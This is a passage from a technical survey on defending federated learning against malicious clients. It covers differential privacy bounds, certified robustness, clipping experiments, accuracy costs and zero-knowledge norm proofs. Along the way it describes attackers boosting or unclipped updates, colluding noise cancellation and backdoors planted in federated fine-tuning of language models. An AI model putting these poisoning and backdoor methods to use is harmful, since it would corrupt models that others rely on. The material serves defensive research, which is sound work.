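The theorem limits only the difference from the clean private model, so it holds even when that model is inaccurate. Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner. Their attacks succeeded when they could poison enough examples, but did less damage than the theorem allows. The true protection may be stronger than the theorem guarantees, or better attacks may exist.

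### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee depends on someone enforcing the norm limit on malicious clients. If clients clip their own updates and nobody checks, an attacker can send an update of norm 30 when the threshold is 3. The server scaled its noise for a norm of 3, so the noise multiplier for this client is a tenth of the value used in the privacy accounting.

The guarantee also requires noise that the attackers can't control, so only noise from the server or from honest clients counts toward it. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) found that backdoors survived when clients added the noise themselves and colluding attackers replaced theirs with noise that cancelled out in the sum.

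Differential privacy must hold for whole clients to give a useful bound on a malicious client's influence. Record-level privacy, which many cross-silo systems use, limits the effect of a single training example. A client that poisons $k = 300$ examples counts as a group of 300, so even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon} = e^{30}$, which is too large to be useful.

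Finally, epsilon must cover every round in which the malicious client can take part. The guarantee for Gboard's US English model assumes that no phone joins more than twice. Suppose a modified phone ignored its timer and joined each of the first 1,024 rounds, and the server did not turn it away. It would contribute $L$ updates to every block of $L$ rounds. With the noise multiplier of 7, the rule used earlier for $\rho$ gives

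$$\rho = \frac{1024 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 1024)}{2 \times 7^2} \approx 21{,}400$$

instead of 0.25, which leaves no guarantee against that phone.

### Certified predictions

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a given size can change a particular prediction. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives one from client-level privacy. The derivation relies on a trusted server to clip the updates and add the noise, so the certificate holds whatever malicious clients send.

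Let $F_A$ be the classifier's confidence in its top class for some input, averaged over the randomness of training, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. By the definition of privacy, one malicious client can lower $F_A$ to no less than $e^{-\varepsilon}(F_A - \delta)$ and raise $F_B$ to no more than $e^{\varepsilon}F_B + \delta$. The top class therefore stays the same if

$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon} F_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

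Group privacy extends this to any number of malicious clients below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}{F_B (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}$$

A smaller epsilon raises $K$ through the factor $1/(2\varepsilon)$, but it also requires more noise, which makes the model less confident and brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together. The certificate is therefore strongest at an intermediate epsilon, whereas the limit on the attacker's expected cost improves steadily as epsilon falls.

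Xie and colleagues tested this on classifying the digits 0 and 1, with 200 clients, 20 of them per round, and $\delta = 0.0029$. The best epsilon was about 0.63, where the model was 97% accurate without an attack and the certificates reached about 4 malicious clients, or 2% of the total. The formula allows few more, because $K$ is 3.4 with confidences of 99% and 1% for the two digits, and only 4.5 even with perfect confidence.

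Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the given number of attackers. It falls to zero just beyond four malicious clients, so four is the most that any test input is certified to withstand. The 97% figure does not apply at that limit. A later passage in the paper is inconsistent with this, giving about 5 malicious clients at an epsilon of about 0.4. Both limits count replacing an honest client with a malicious one as a single step. McMahan and colleagues' definition counts it as two, which would halve the certified numbers of clients.

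The best epsilons were even lower on two other two-class tasks, about 0.15 for airplanes against birds and about 0.22 for positive against negative tweets. The certificates covered fewer attackers when clients' data differed more. Clipping to a fixed threshold certified the most attackers on the digits, but clipping to the median norm did better on the other two tasks.

Record-level privacy offered much less protection in the same experiments. At an epsilon of about 0.4 on the digits, client-level privacy certified robustness against about 5 malicious clients, who held about 1,250 poisoned images by Xie and colleagues' count. Record-level privacy certified robustness against about 12 poisoned images, though in a system of only 10 clients. The record-level certificate also assumes that malicious clients run the training code correctly and corrupt only their data.

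The certificates take a lot of computation, because the average confidences require many separately trained models. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each certified accuracy, and each additional model trained on the clients' data weakens the privacy guarantee. On the airplane and bird images, certifying predictions against 4 malicious clients with 80% statistical confidence brought the total epsilon to 10.15. If a company trains and releases only one model, differential privacy still limits the probability of a bad outcome, but the company has no certificate for individual predictions.

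### Certificates with less noise

In the earlier *CRFL*, the same research group (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different method, which needs less noise than a strong privacy guarantee would require. The server averages the updates as usual, clips the norm of the whole global model, and adds Gaussian noise before sending the model out. To classify an input after training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote.

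The certificate covers the size of the backdoor pattern. For each input it gives a radius $r$. If the pattern that the attackers added to their training examples has a norm below $r$, the vote comes out as it would have without the pattern. For $R$ identical attackers who strike together in one round, the formula simplifies to

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,R\,L\,a}\,\sqrt{-\ln\!\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}$$

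Here $\sigma$ is the training noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of votes for the top two classes. $L$ limits how much the gradient can change for a given change in the input. The quantity $a$ is the product of an attacker's weight in the average, boost factor, number of local steps, learning rate and share of poisoned examples.

In the default digit task there are 20 clients and one attacker. The attacker poisons 5% of each batch, takes 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and boosts its update by 10, so $a = 0.00075$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, $L = 4.1$ and vote shares of 70% and 10%, the radius is about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four pixels from black to white makes a pattern of norm 2, which is larger than the radius. The radius is inversely proportional to the number of attackers and to the boost factor, so an attacker who boosted by 100 would reduce it to 0.13.

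The simplified formula leaves out a factor for the clean rounds after the attack. This factor should increase the radius as honest clients train the backdoor away. On the digit task, however, the clipping threshold in those rounds is more than 300 times the noise, which makes the factor indistinguishable from 1. This fits the 2021 experiments, where more rounds did not increase the largest radius.

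The proof requires a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, and the experiments used logistic regression instead of a deep network. The proof also assumes that attackers train normally on examples containing the attack's pattern and then scale the resulting update. It doesn't cover attackers who submit arbitrary updates. The radius depends on how much the attackers scale their updates, which the server cannot observe.

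*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which proposes a competing method, gives the most precise accuracy figures for CRFL. It lists accuracies of 64% to 74% across several settings, and certified accuracies of 59% to 70%. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that CRFL stopped a new backdoor attack only with so much noise that the model lost a great deal of accuracy.

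### Combining privacy with robust aggregation

Group privacy gives a useful guarantee against only a few attackers. Replacing the average with a rule that resists malicious updates, such as the median, usually requires more noise because such rules usually have higher sensitivity. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) gives the example of the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, where changing the 5 to a 4 moves the average by 0.2 and the median by 1. With 500 values, the same change would move the average by 0.002 but could still move the median by 1.

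In their work on client-level privacy, Xie and colleagues argue that their certificates still hold when an operator adds other defenses, because further processing cannot weaken a privacy guarantee. This is true of steps that come after the noise, but a median that replaces the average comes before it, so the operator has to recalculate how much noise to add.

Gu and colleagues therefore start from Karimireddy and colleagues' centered clipping with momentum, which still takes an average. In the simplest private version, each client adds noise to its own gradients. For the same privacy, this leaves more noise in the average than if the server added it, five times as much with 25 clients.

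Noise from the clients also weakens the defense against attackers. Without privacy, the error of Karimireddy and colleagues' method after $T$ rounds is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{T} \cdot \frac{1 + b}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the number of malicious clients and $\rho^2$ is now the random variation in an honest client's gradient. Noise that clients add to their gradients increases $\rho^2$. With no attackers, the second fraction is $1/n$, so a larger system averages the noise away. If 10% of the clients are malicious, the fraction is $1/n + 0.1$ and never falls below 0.1, however many clients join. Privacy, robustness and accuracy then conflict, because a rule that has to tolerate attackers cannot average out all the noise that protects the honest clients.

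DP-BREM avoids part of this conflict by having a trusted server add the noise after combining the clients' momentum, so the noise does not make honest clients look more different from one another. But momentum complicates the privacy calculation because each training example keeps influencing later rounds. With a momentum of 0.9, an example used once has a weight of 0.1 in that round, 0.09 in the next and 0.081 in the one after. Gu and colleagues account for this influence and prove that the noise slows convergence only slightly. At the same epsilon and under several attacks, DP-BREM was more accurate than the methods they compared it with on two handwritten-character datasets and CIFAR-10. A second version, DP-BREM+, uses cryptography so that clients do not have to trust the server with their data.

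DP-BREM's differential privacy guarantee protects individual records, such as those of a hospital's patients. The group-privacy limit is therefore too weak to be useful against a malicious hospital that controls thousands of records, and the protection comes from momentum and centered clipping. Gu and colleagues designed DP-BREM against attackers who try to stop the model from converging, so their convergence proof does not rule out a backdoor in a model that converges well.

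## Measured protection and its cost in accuracy

The guarantees from differential privacy cover only a few attackers, and clipping without noise gives no guarantee about the finished model. Researchers have to attack the defense to measure how it performs against larger groups.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested norm clipping early on, using a next-word prediction model and 1,000 clients per round. The malicious clients knew the clipping threshold, because the server sends it to every client. They trained the backdoor without a limit and then scaled the update down to fit. With 50 malicious clients, or 5%, in a single round, the backdoor still worked, though much better for some trigger sentences than for others. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoored update exceeded a threshold of 15. The tests that varied the noise under that threshold left these sentences out, so they covered only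 the five that were easier to backdoor.

Noise of 0.1 per parameter still left a backdoor accuracy of 25%. With a clipping threshold of 15, 50 attackers can move the average by $50 \times 15/1000 = 0.75$. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, this shift is 7.5 times the noise along the same direction. The noise would also be at least four times what McMahan and colleagues' next-word model tolerated, which is consistent with the large drop in main-task accuracy under the low thresholds and heavy noise that stopped the attack.

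Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control 5% of the clients in a round, which is debatable for phones. If the server selects clients at random, an attacker needs about 5% of all phones to reach that share regularly, or about 750,000 phones for Gboard's US English model. An attacker with 1% of phones would have about ten clients in a round of 1,000 and would practically never have 50.

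### Clipping, weak DP and full differential privacy compared

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared five options: no defense, clipping alone, weak DP, noise added by the clients, and noise added by the server. Their first series of experiments followed Sun and colleagues' setup, with one malicious client in each of 300 rounds. Each client trained for five passes over its own data, the server learning rate was 1, and the results are averages of five runs.

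| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 2,400 | 24 | A white pixel in the bottom-right corner makes any digit a 0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 10 | Red cars become cats |
| Reddit posts, next word | 51,548 | about 10 | Three sentences about London end with the attacker's word |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 660,120 | about 99 | Tweets containing "I feel great" become negative |

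On the digits, the model was 94% accurate without an attack. The results with the attack were as follows.

| Defense on EMNIST | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, threshold 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping, threshold 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Weak DP, threshold 5 and noise of 0.025 | 16% | about 90% |
| Noise from clients, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
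| Noise from clients, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| Noise from the server, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Noise from the server, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |

The paper reports both 62% and 69% for the same setting. The epsilon values for client-added and server-added noise are also not comparable, because here client noise protects single records and server noise protects whole clients.

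The paper's introduction reports that differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 3$ cuts backdoor accuracy to 6% or 10%, while clipping leaves it at 37% and weak DP at 16%. Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better, with a limited loss of accuracy. But the 37% and 16% figures both come from a clipping threshold of 5. Clipping at 3 without noise cut backdoor accuracy to 7%, one point above the best private run. It also kept accuracy on the main task, reading digits, at about 90%, compared with 78% for the private model. For an operator who cares only about this backdoor, the lower threshold is the better choice.

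At $\varepsilon = 8$, server-side privacy did worse than clipping at 3 on both measures, and no better than clipping at 5. This suggests that the private runs used a threshold above 3, since adding noise should not make a backdoor stronger. A fair test would vary the noise at a fixed threshold, but the comparison has no run with a threshold of 3 and a little noise.

Anyone reproducing these runs should check how much noise was added and where. Naseri and colleagues call the 0.025 a variance but write it as $\sigma$, the same ambiguity as in Sun and colleagues' paper. They also describe adding the noise to each update, in which case averaging over 24 clients would shrink its standard deviation almost fivefold. Their pseudocode for server-side noise divides by the sampling probability but not by the number of clients, which is probably a misprint because with 2,400 clients it would make the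 noise 2,400 times too large.

### The other three datasets

In the next table, each cell gives backdoor accuracy first and main-task accuracy second. Reddit has a range because there are three trigger sentences.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 84% | 78–83%, 19% | 95%, 80% |
| Clipping | 26%, little changed (threshold 10) | 60–70%, 20% (threshold 10) | 43%, little changed (threshold 15) |
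| Weak DP | 14%, little changed | 55–60%, 17% | 35%, little changed |
| Noise from clients | 10%, 67% ($\varepsilon = 2.5$) | 43–55%, 15% ($\varepsilon = 1.7$) | 20%, 58% ($\varepsilon = 1.9$) |
| Noise from the server | 8%, 78% ($\varepsilon = 2.8$) | 39–50%, 16% ($\varepsilon = 1.2$) | 15%, 55% ($\varepsilon = 2.2$) |

Here the private runs stopped more of the backdoor than clipping did, but Naseri and colleagues report only one clipping threshold for each of these datasets, so it is unclear whether a lower one would have closed the gap, as it did on the digits. On CIFAR-10, a weaker privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 6$ left the backdoor at 48%, compared with 26% for clipping alone.

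The thresholds also allow very different amounts of influence. On CIFAR-10 and Reddit, one of ten clients was malicious and the threshold was 10, so the attacker could move the model by up to 1 each round. The limit was 0.125 on EMNIST with a threshold of 3, and 0.15 on Sentiment140. The higher limit may partly explain why clipping did so little on Reddit. Another likely reason is that the trigger sentences are rare in honest users' posts, like the European 7s in Lycklama and colleagues' test.

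Sentiment140 has two labels in about equal numbers, so a model that guesses is right about half the time. The private model, at 55%, had learned almost nothing, so its backdoor accuracy of 15% is little evidence of a useful defense. On Reddit, Naseri and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as very small compared with the other datasets, but the model fell from 19% to 16%, losing about one correct prediction in six. On the same kind of task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured a drop from 19.3% to 16.2% when they replaced the average with a median, and they called it large.

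Part of the accuracy loss comes from having few clients per round. McMahan and colleagues' private language model lost only 0.13 points, but they assumed 5,000 clients per round, while Naseri and colleagues had about ten.

### What the extra noise pays for

Full differential privacy also protects against attacks that clipping does nothing to stop. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker can be a malicious client or a curious server. Naseri and colleagues tested this attack with four clients and a CIFAR-100 image classifier. A malicious client who also sent manipulated updates guessed correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

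| Defense | Correct membership guesses | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 82% |
| Clipping, threshold 15 | 74% | 81% |
| Weak DP, threshold 15 and noise of 0.006 | 71% | 76% |
| Noise from clients, $\varepsilon = 8.6$ | 55% | 68% |
| Noise from the server, $\varepsilon = 5.8$ | 52% | 69% |

An operator who needs this protection has to accept most of the accuracy loss anyway, and also gets some defense against backdoors. In this test, weak DP lowered accuracy by six points and barely hindered the attacker.

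### Many attackers

In their second series, Naseri and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients. On EMNIST and CIFAR-10, the same 100 clients took part in every round, so this setup resembles a cross-silo system. On Reddit and Sentiment140, the server picked 100 clients per round.

With half of the clients malicious, clipping still weakened the backdoors but no longer came close to stopping them. On EMNIST, clipping at a threshold of 5 reduced backdoor accuracy from 98% to 47%, and weak DP reduced it to 42%. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced it from 85% to 68%, and weak DP reduced it to 60%. The defenses also reduced main-task accuracy more than before, from 96% to 91% with clipping and 84% with weak DP on EMNIST, and from 86% to 78% with clipping and 75% with weak DP on CIFAR-10.

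Server-side differential privacy was tested against smaller groups of malicious clients. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, it cut the success rate of the EMNIST backdoor from 67% to 20% at $\varepsilon = 3$, but main-task accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate fell from 58% to 30%, and main-task accuracy fell to 79%. With 10% of the Reddit clients malicious, the three backdoor sentences still succeeded 42% to 50% of the time.

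These numbers fit the theory in the previous section, where ten colluding clients at $\varepsilon = 3$ are far beyond what group privacy covers. Any remaining protection came from the smaller updates and the noise, and was not guaranteed. The clipping runs again used a threshold of 5 on EMNIST, so they don't show how well a threshold of 3 would work against ten attackers.

### When only honest clients add noise

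The client-side noise results in the tables above assume that malicious clients add noise too. Naseri and colleagues also ran the experiment with malicious clients that added no noise, and the backdoors then worked better than with no defense. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, main-task accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST and from about 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10.

When clients apply the clipping and noise themselves, attackers can skip both steps while honest clients follow them. The attackers' updates then carry more weight in the average than they would in an unprotected system, so the defense is worse than none against attackers who switch it off.

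Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, studied the same weakness with untargeted attacks, in which two malicious clients out of 20 trained the model to be wrong. On MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 5% to 85% even though the attackers clipped their gradients and added the prescribed noise. The same attack raised the error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 37% to 61%. A version that also scaled the updates up, using the known number of clients, raised it to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

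The protocol in these runs limits each gradient during local training but not the update that a client sends to the server. A server that clipped the updates would have shrunk the scaled update. The noise also gave clients little privacy in return for the lost accuracy, with an epsilon of 13 on MNIST and 85 on CIFAR-10.

Client-side noise can also help malicious clients get past servers that filter out suspicious updates. Li and colleagues found that the noise hides what makes these clients' updates unusual, though it also weakens their backdoor. Malicious clients who skip the noise get a stronger backdoor but are easier to detect. The colluding attackers described earlier avoid this trade-off because their noise cancels out. Their backdoors succeeded 90.3% of the time across four image and text datasets and six defenses, including Nguyen and colleagues' system of filtering, clipping and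 noise. That was 1.74 times the rate of the simpler attacks (about 52%).

### Separating the cost of clipping from the cost of noise

The accuracy losses that Naseri and colleagues reported combine the bias from clipping with the damage from noise. Zhang and colleagues measured these effects one after the other, without attackers. They used 1,920 clients with 80 per round, again set the threshold to half the average update norm, and added enough noise for client-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The table gives the loss from clipping and the further loss from noise, both in percentage points.

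| Network | Parameters | EMNIST: clipping, noise | CIFAR-10: clipping, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 159,000 (616,000 on CIFAR-10) | 1.84, 0.29 | 7.39, 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.47, 0.16 | 4.83, −0.18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 0.35, 1.62 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | −0.15, 3.76 (at $\varepsilon = 5$) | 0.53, 5.15 |

The two simpler networks lost accuracy mainly through clipping, and the two deeper ones mainly through noise. Noise lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points. This fits Zhang and colleagues' convergence bound, in which the noise term grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The bound also worsens with a constant that can rise steeply with depth, which they suggest is one reason MobileNetV2, with 24 layers, loses more accuracy to noise than the larger but shallower AlexNet. They conjecture that private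 training works best with a structured network that is neither very large nor very deep.

The choice between clipping and weak DP depends partly on the network. Clipping causes little accuracy loss in a deep network, but the operator should expect each increase in noise to reduce accuracy further. In a simple network, clipping already causes most of the accuracy loss from weak DP.

The clipping bias also grows with the differences between clients. The effect was modest on CIFAR-10, as the earlier section on clipping described, but larger for AlexNet on EMNIST. There, AlexNet lost 0.19 points of accuracy when all clients had similar digits and 3.60 points when each client's images came mostly from two classes. ResNet-18 lost 0.02 and 0.10 points in the same two settings. Real clients differ considerably, so a simulation that assigns examples to clients at random will underestimate the loss.

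On EMNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that clipping and noise lowered AlexNet's accuracy by less than two points at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. Naseri and colleagues lost 12 points or more at the weaker setting of $\varepsilon = 3$. The networks and data splits differ, but Zhang and colleagues also averaged across 80 clients per round instead of 24 and set the threshold low, and both choices reduce the noise. The 12-point loss comes from one configuration, and an operator with more clients per round can expect a smaller loss.

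### Who loses the accuracy

Average accuracy can fall by only a point or two while accuracy for a few people falls much more. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) studied this mostly in centralized training, using an algorithm that clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. They trained a digit recognizer on data with only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit.

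| Training | Accuracy on 8 |
|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise ($\varepsilon = 6.23$) | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which was well represented, fell only from 99% to 98% with clipping and noise together. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the rare digit by four points, and the combination lowered it by twenty.

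Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain this by the size of the gradients. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, and the model is bad at them, so their gradients are large. At the start of ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a norm of 12, against less than 3 for the other digits. Clipping shortens the largest gradients most, which slows learning on the 8s. If no noise is added, the clipped gradients still add up over time, because they change parts of the model that the other digits leave alone. Noise without clipping leaves the gradients large enough to stand out. When the two are combined, the noise hides the clipped gradients and the model never learns the digit properly. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised epsilon, and longer training did not help.

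The pattern also appeared in other tasks. A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. A tweet classifier lost more accuracy on African-American English than on Standard American English. But a private model that classified plants and animals still recognized reptiles well, even though they were relatively rare in its data.

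One federated learning experiment clipped whole updates, as the defense against malicious clients does. It trained a next-word model on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round, a clipping threshold of 8 or 10 and noise of 0.001. These settings give a noise multiplier of about 0.01, which counts as weak DP in this report. Overall accuracy stayed above 18%, compared with 18.3% for the unprotected model, but training took two to three times as many rounds. The protected model used fewer different words and was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It was much more accurate for users with tiny vocabularies, but many of their posts consisted of emojis and symbols that the experiment had replaced with a single placeholder, which is easy to predict.

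Noise too weak to provide privacy can still reduce accuracy for some users. Simple posts produce small updates that point in similar directions, while more unusual posts produce large updates that clipping shrinks.

The accuracy lost to clipping and noise is hard to separate from the protection they provide. A backdoor appears in the updates of only a few clients, but so does a regional dialect or an uncommon way of writing a 7. Clipping limits the length of an update and noise affects every direction alike, so neither distinguishes an attacker from an unusual but honest client. An operator can at least measure the damage by reporting accuracy separately for the smallest groups.

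Common remedies for unequal accuracy, such as showing the model rare examples more often or giving them more weight, cannot be added directly to private training because they raise the influence of single examples above the limit the noise was meant to cover. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) looks for a training method that avoids the problem.

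### Newer tests and fine-tuned language models

Most of these measurements date from 2018 to 2021. They cover small networks trained from scratch, and their exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. Malicious clients took part throughout both of Naseri and colleagues' series, so neither series measured how long a backdoor lasts after the attackers leave.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors that includes norm clipping, starts the attack only after the model has converged and selects clients at random. After the attack stops, training continues for another 300 rounds to see whether the backdoor fades. *BackFed* also fixes the server learning rate at 0.1 for every defense that uses one. This makes the comparison more even, but a rate of 0.1 by itself reduces each client's influence tenfold compared with a rate of 1, so the scores for clipping may partly reflect the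 low rate.

The largest change is that companies now often fine-tune a large language model that someone else has trained, and these models have far more parameters than any network above. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested clipping and noise in the federated fine-tuning of language models that answer questions. Each client clipped its update to a norm of 5 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$ times that threshold, or 0.0005 per parameter. This was the most noise under which training stayed stable, and the models were still clearly worse than without noise. The paper describes the setting as light noise, not as a practical privacy defense.

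If a client fine-tunes a billion parameters, noise of 0.0005 on each has a norm of about $0.0005 \times \sqrt{10^9} \approx 16$, three times the largest update norm that clipping allows. If it fine-tunes only a small add-on with ten million parameters, the norm is about 1.6. Training fewer parameters should therefore reduce the accuracy lost to noise, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' bound. The attacker in that paper is the server, so its results measure how much accuracy the defense loses, not how well it protects against malicious clients.

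The protection may also be weaker than on the older tasks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues from the same year on federated instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow instructions. Less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, and the poisoned data was spread across honest clients. The backdoors succeeded more than 85% of the time, and existing federated defenses, which look for malicious clients, did not detect the attacks.

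Clipping would probably give little protection here as well, because each client contributes a small push in the same direction and none needs to send an unusually long update. In the bound $\eta m C/n$ from the section on clipping, $m$ would count every client that holds poisoned data, so if most clients do, the bound is close to the full threshold.

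## Enforcing the bound when the server cannot see individual updates

The limits described so far hold only if every update in the average has a norm of at most $C$. When clients clip their own updates and secure aggregation hides everything but the sum, a malicious client can skip the clipping, and the server cannot detect this.

With 30 clients and a threshold of 3, a client that skips the clipping and sends an update of norm 3,000 moves the model by 100 instead of 0.1. This can also happen in large rounds. With Gboard's 6,500 clients, a threshold of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7, an update of norm 6,500 moves the model by 1, which is 186 times the standard deviation of the noise in the average. The privacy guarantee therefore no longer limits that client's influence on the model. Honest clients keep their privacy because their own updates are still clipped.

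Secure aggregation computes sums modulo a fixed number, but the modulus is too large to stop an attacker because it has to hold the sum of all $n$ clients' entries. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) starts from a basic protocol in which the modulus can be exactly $n$ times the range of one honest entry. One client can therefore submit entries about $n$ times as large as an honest client's, which is the boost that model replacement needs.

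### Proving a norm without revealing the update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the hidden update has a norm within the threshold. Lycklama and colleagues built such proofs into secure aggregation in their system, RoFL. A round works as follows:

1. The server announces the threshold. Each client trains, clips its update and rounds every entry to a whole number of 8 or 16 bits.
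2. The client sends a commitment to each entry. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later.
3. The client attaches a proof that the committed entries satisfy the bound.
4. The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.
5. The server combines the remaining commitments and recovers the sum of the updates.

For an entry $w$ and a random mask $r$, the commitment is the pair

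$$\left(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r}\right)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out an exponent from the result. Multiplying commitments adds the hidden numbers. If two clients hold 3 and 5, the product of the first parts is $g^{3}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{5}h^{r_2} = g^{8}h^{r_1+r_2}$. Secure aggregation gives the server the total mask $r_1 + r_2$, so it can divide out the second factor and is left with $g^{8}$. It then has to find the exponent 8. This is feasible because the sum is small, around 32 bits, and it took 0.39 seconds for 262,000 entries.

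The second part of the pair guards against a client that proves a valid norm but then gives false information about its masks, which would corrupt the sum. The server checks that the product of all the second parts equals $g$ raised to the total mask. If it does not, the server abandons the round and starts again with other clients.

### Bounding the largest entry and the L2 norm

To limit the largest entry, the client gives a range proof for each entry, which shows that the hidden number lies between two limits. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that needs no trusted setup and can merge the range proofs for all entries into one. For $\ell$ entries and a range of $b$ bits, the merged proof contains $2(\log_2 b + \log_2 \ell) + 4$ group elements. With 8 bits and 262,144 entries, that is 46 elements, or about 1.5 kilobytes.

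The L2 norm is harder to check because the arithmetic is modular. Suppose the modulus is 101 and the threshold is 3, so the sum of squares must stay below 9. A malicious client could submit an update whose only nonzero entry is 45. The square of 45 is 2,025, which is 5 modulo 101, so the update would pass the test even though its norm is 15 times the threshold.

RoFL prevents wraparound by first requiring each client to prove that every entry of its update is smaller than the threshold, which is true of any honest update. The squares of the entries are then too small to wrap around the modulus, which has about 250 bits. The client also commits to the square of each entry, proves that these squares match the entries, and proves that their sum is below the squared threshold.

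The proof must apply to the vector that enters the sum, so if the server weights clients by their number of examples, each client has to prove that the norm of its weighted update is within the bound.

The threshold can also follow the median of the norms that clients report. To keep the norms private, operators can instead estimate a bound from public data or approximate the median with a cryptographic protocol. The one-bit method of Andrew and colleagues needs a check on each bit, which Bell and colleagues' proofs for binary vectors could provide.

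### What RoFL costs

On cloud machines, creating the L2 proof for a model with 262,000 parameters took 157 seconds with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds with two. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as the plain update. Almost all of this data was commitments and proofs that they are well formed, because a client needs several group elements for every parameter. The server took 19 to 20 seconds to check each client, so checking 500 clients in a round would take about 2.7 hours on one such machine, although the work is easy to divide among several.

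Lycklama and colleagues reduced these costs in three ways:

- **Checking a sample of entries.** After the clients have committed, the server picks random entries and asks for range proofs only for those. This cut proof creation from 154 seconds to 9.
- **Training fewer numbers.** Clients train a small set of numbers that a fixed matrix expands into a full update with the same norm. On CIFAR-10, reducing 273,000 parameters to 40,000 cut the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.
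- **Checking proofs later.** The server starts the next round while it is still checking the last one, and goes back if a proof fails. This made training on CIFAR-10 39% faster.

Checking only a sample of the entries weakens the protection. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the entries, and they accept a one in 100 million chance of missing such an attack. By the usual sampling formula, the server then needs to check about 3,700 of the 262,000 entries, or 1.4%. An attacker who exceeds the limit in only ten entries would escape detection about 87% of the time.

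Lycklama and colleagues think that an attack exploiting the unchecked entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues, criticizing another system that samples entries, argue that changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model. Sampling does not work for the L2 bound at all, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

### Smaller proofs with one server

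Bell and colleagues avoid a separate commitment for each entry. Their clients commit to the whole update $x$ with one group element of 256 bits:

$$h^{r} \prod_{i} g_i^{x_i}$$

Each client still sends its masked update as in ordinary secure aggregation, and proves that the masked values match the commitment. The clients then prove together that their masks add up to the total the server recovered. This avoids having each client prove that it generated its own masks correctly, which would take a lot of computation.

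One L2 check relies on Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. Suppose the squared norm must be at most 9 and the update is $(2, 1, 1)$, with a squared norm of 6. The client writes the difference as $3 = 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$ and proves that all seven squares add up to 9. If the squared norm were 10, the client would need four squares that add up to −1, which is impossible for whole numbers.

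In modular arithmetic, the squares of a large update can wrap around and add up to a small norm, so the client must also prove that its numbers are too small to wrap around. A rough bound is enough because the modulus is so large. The norm check itself is exact, and the approximate proof is used only to rule out wraparound.

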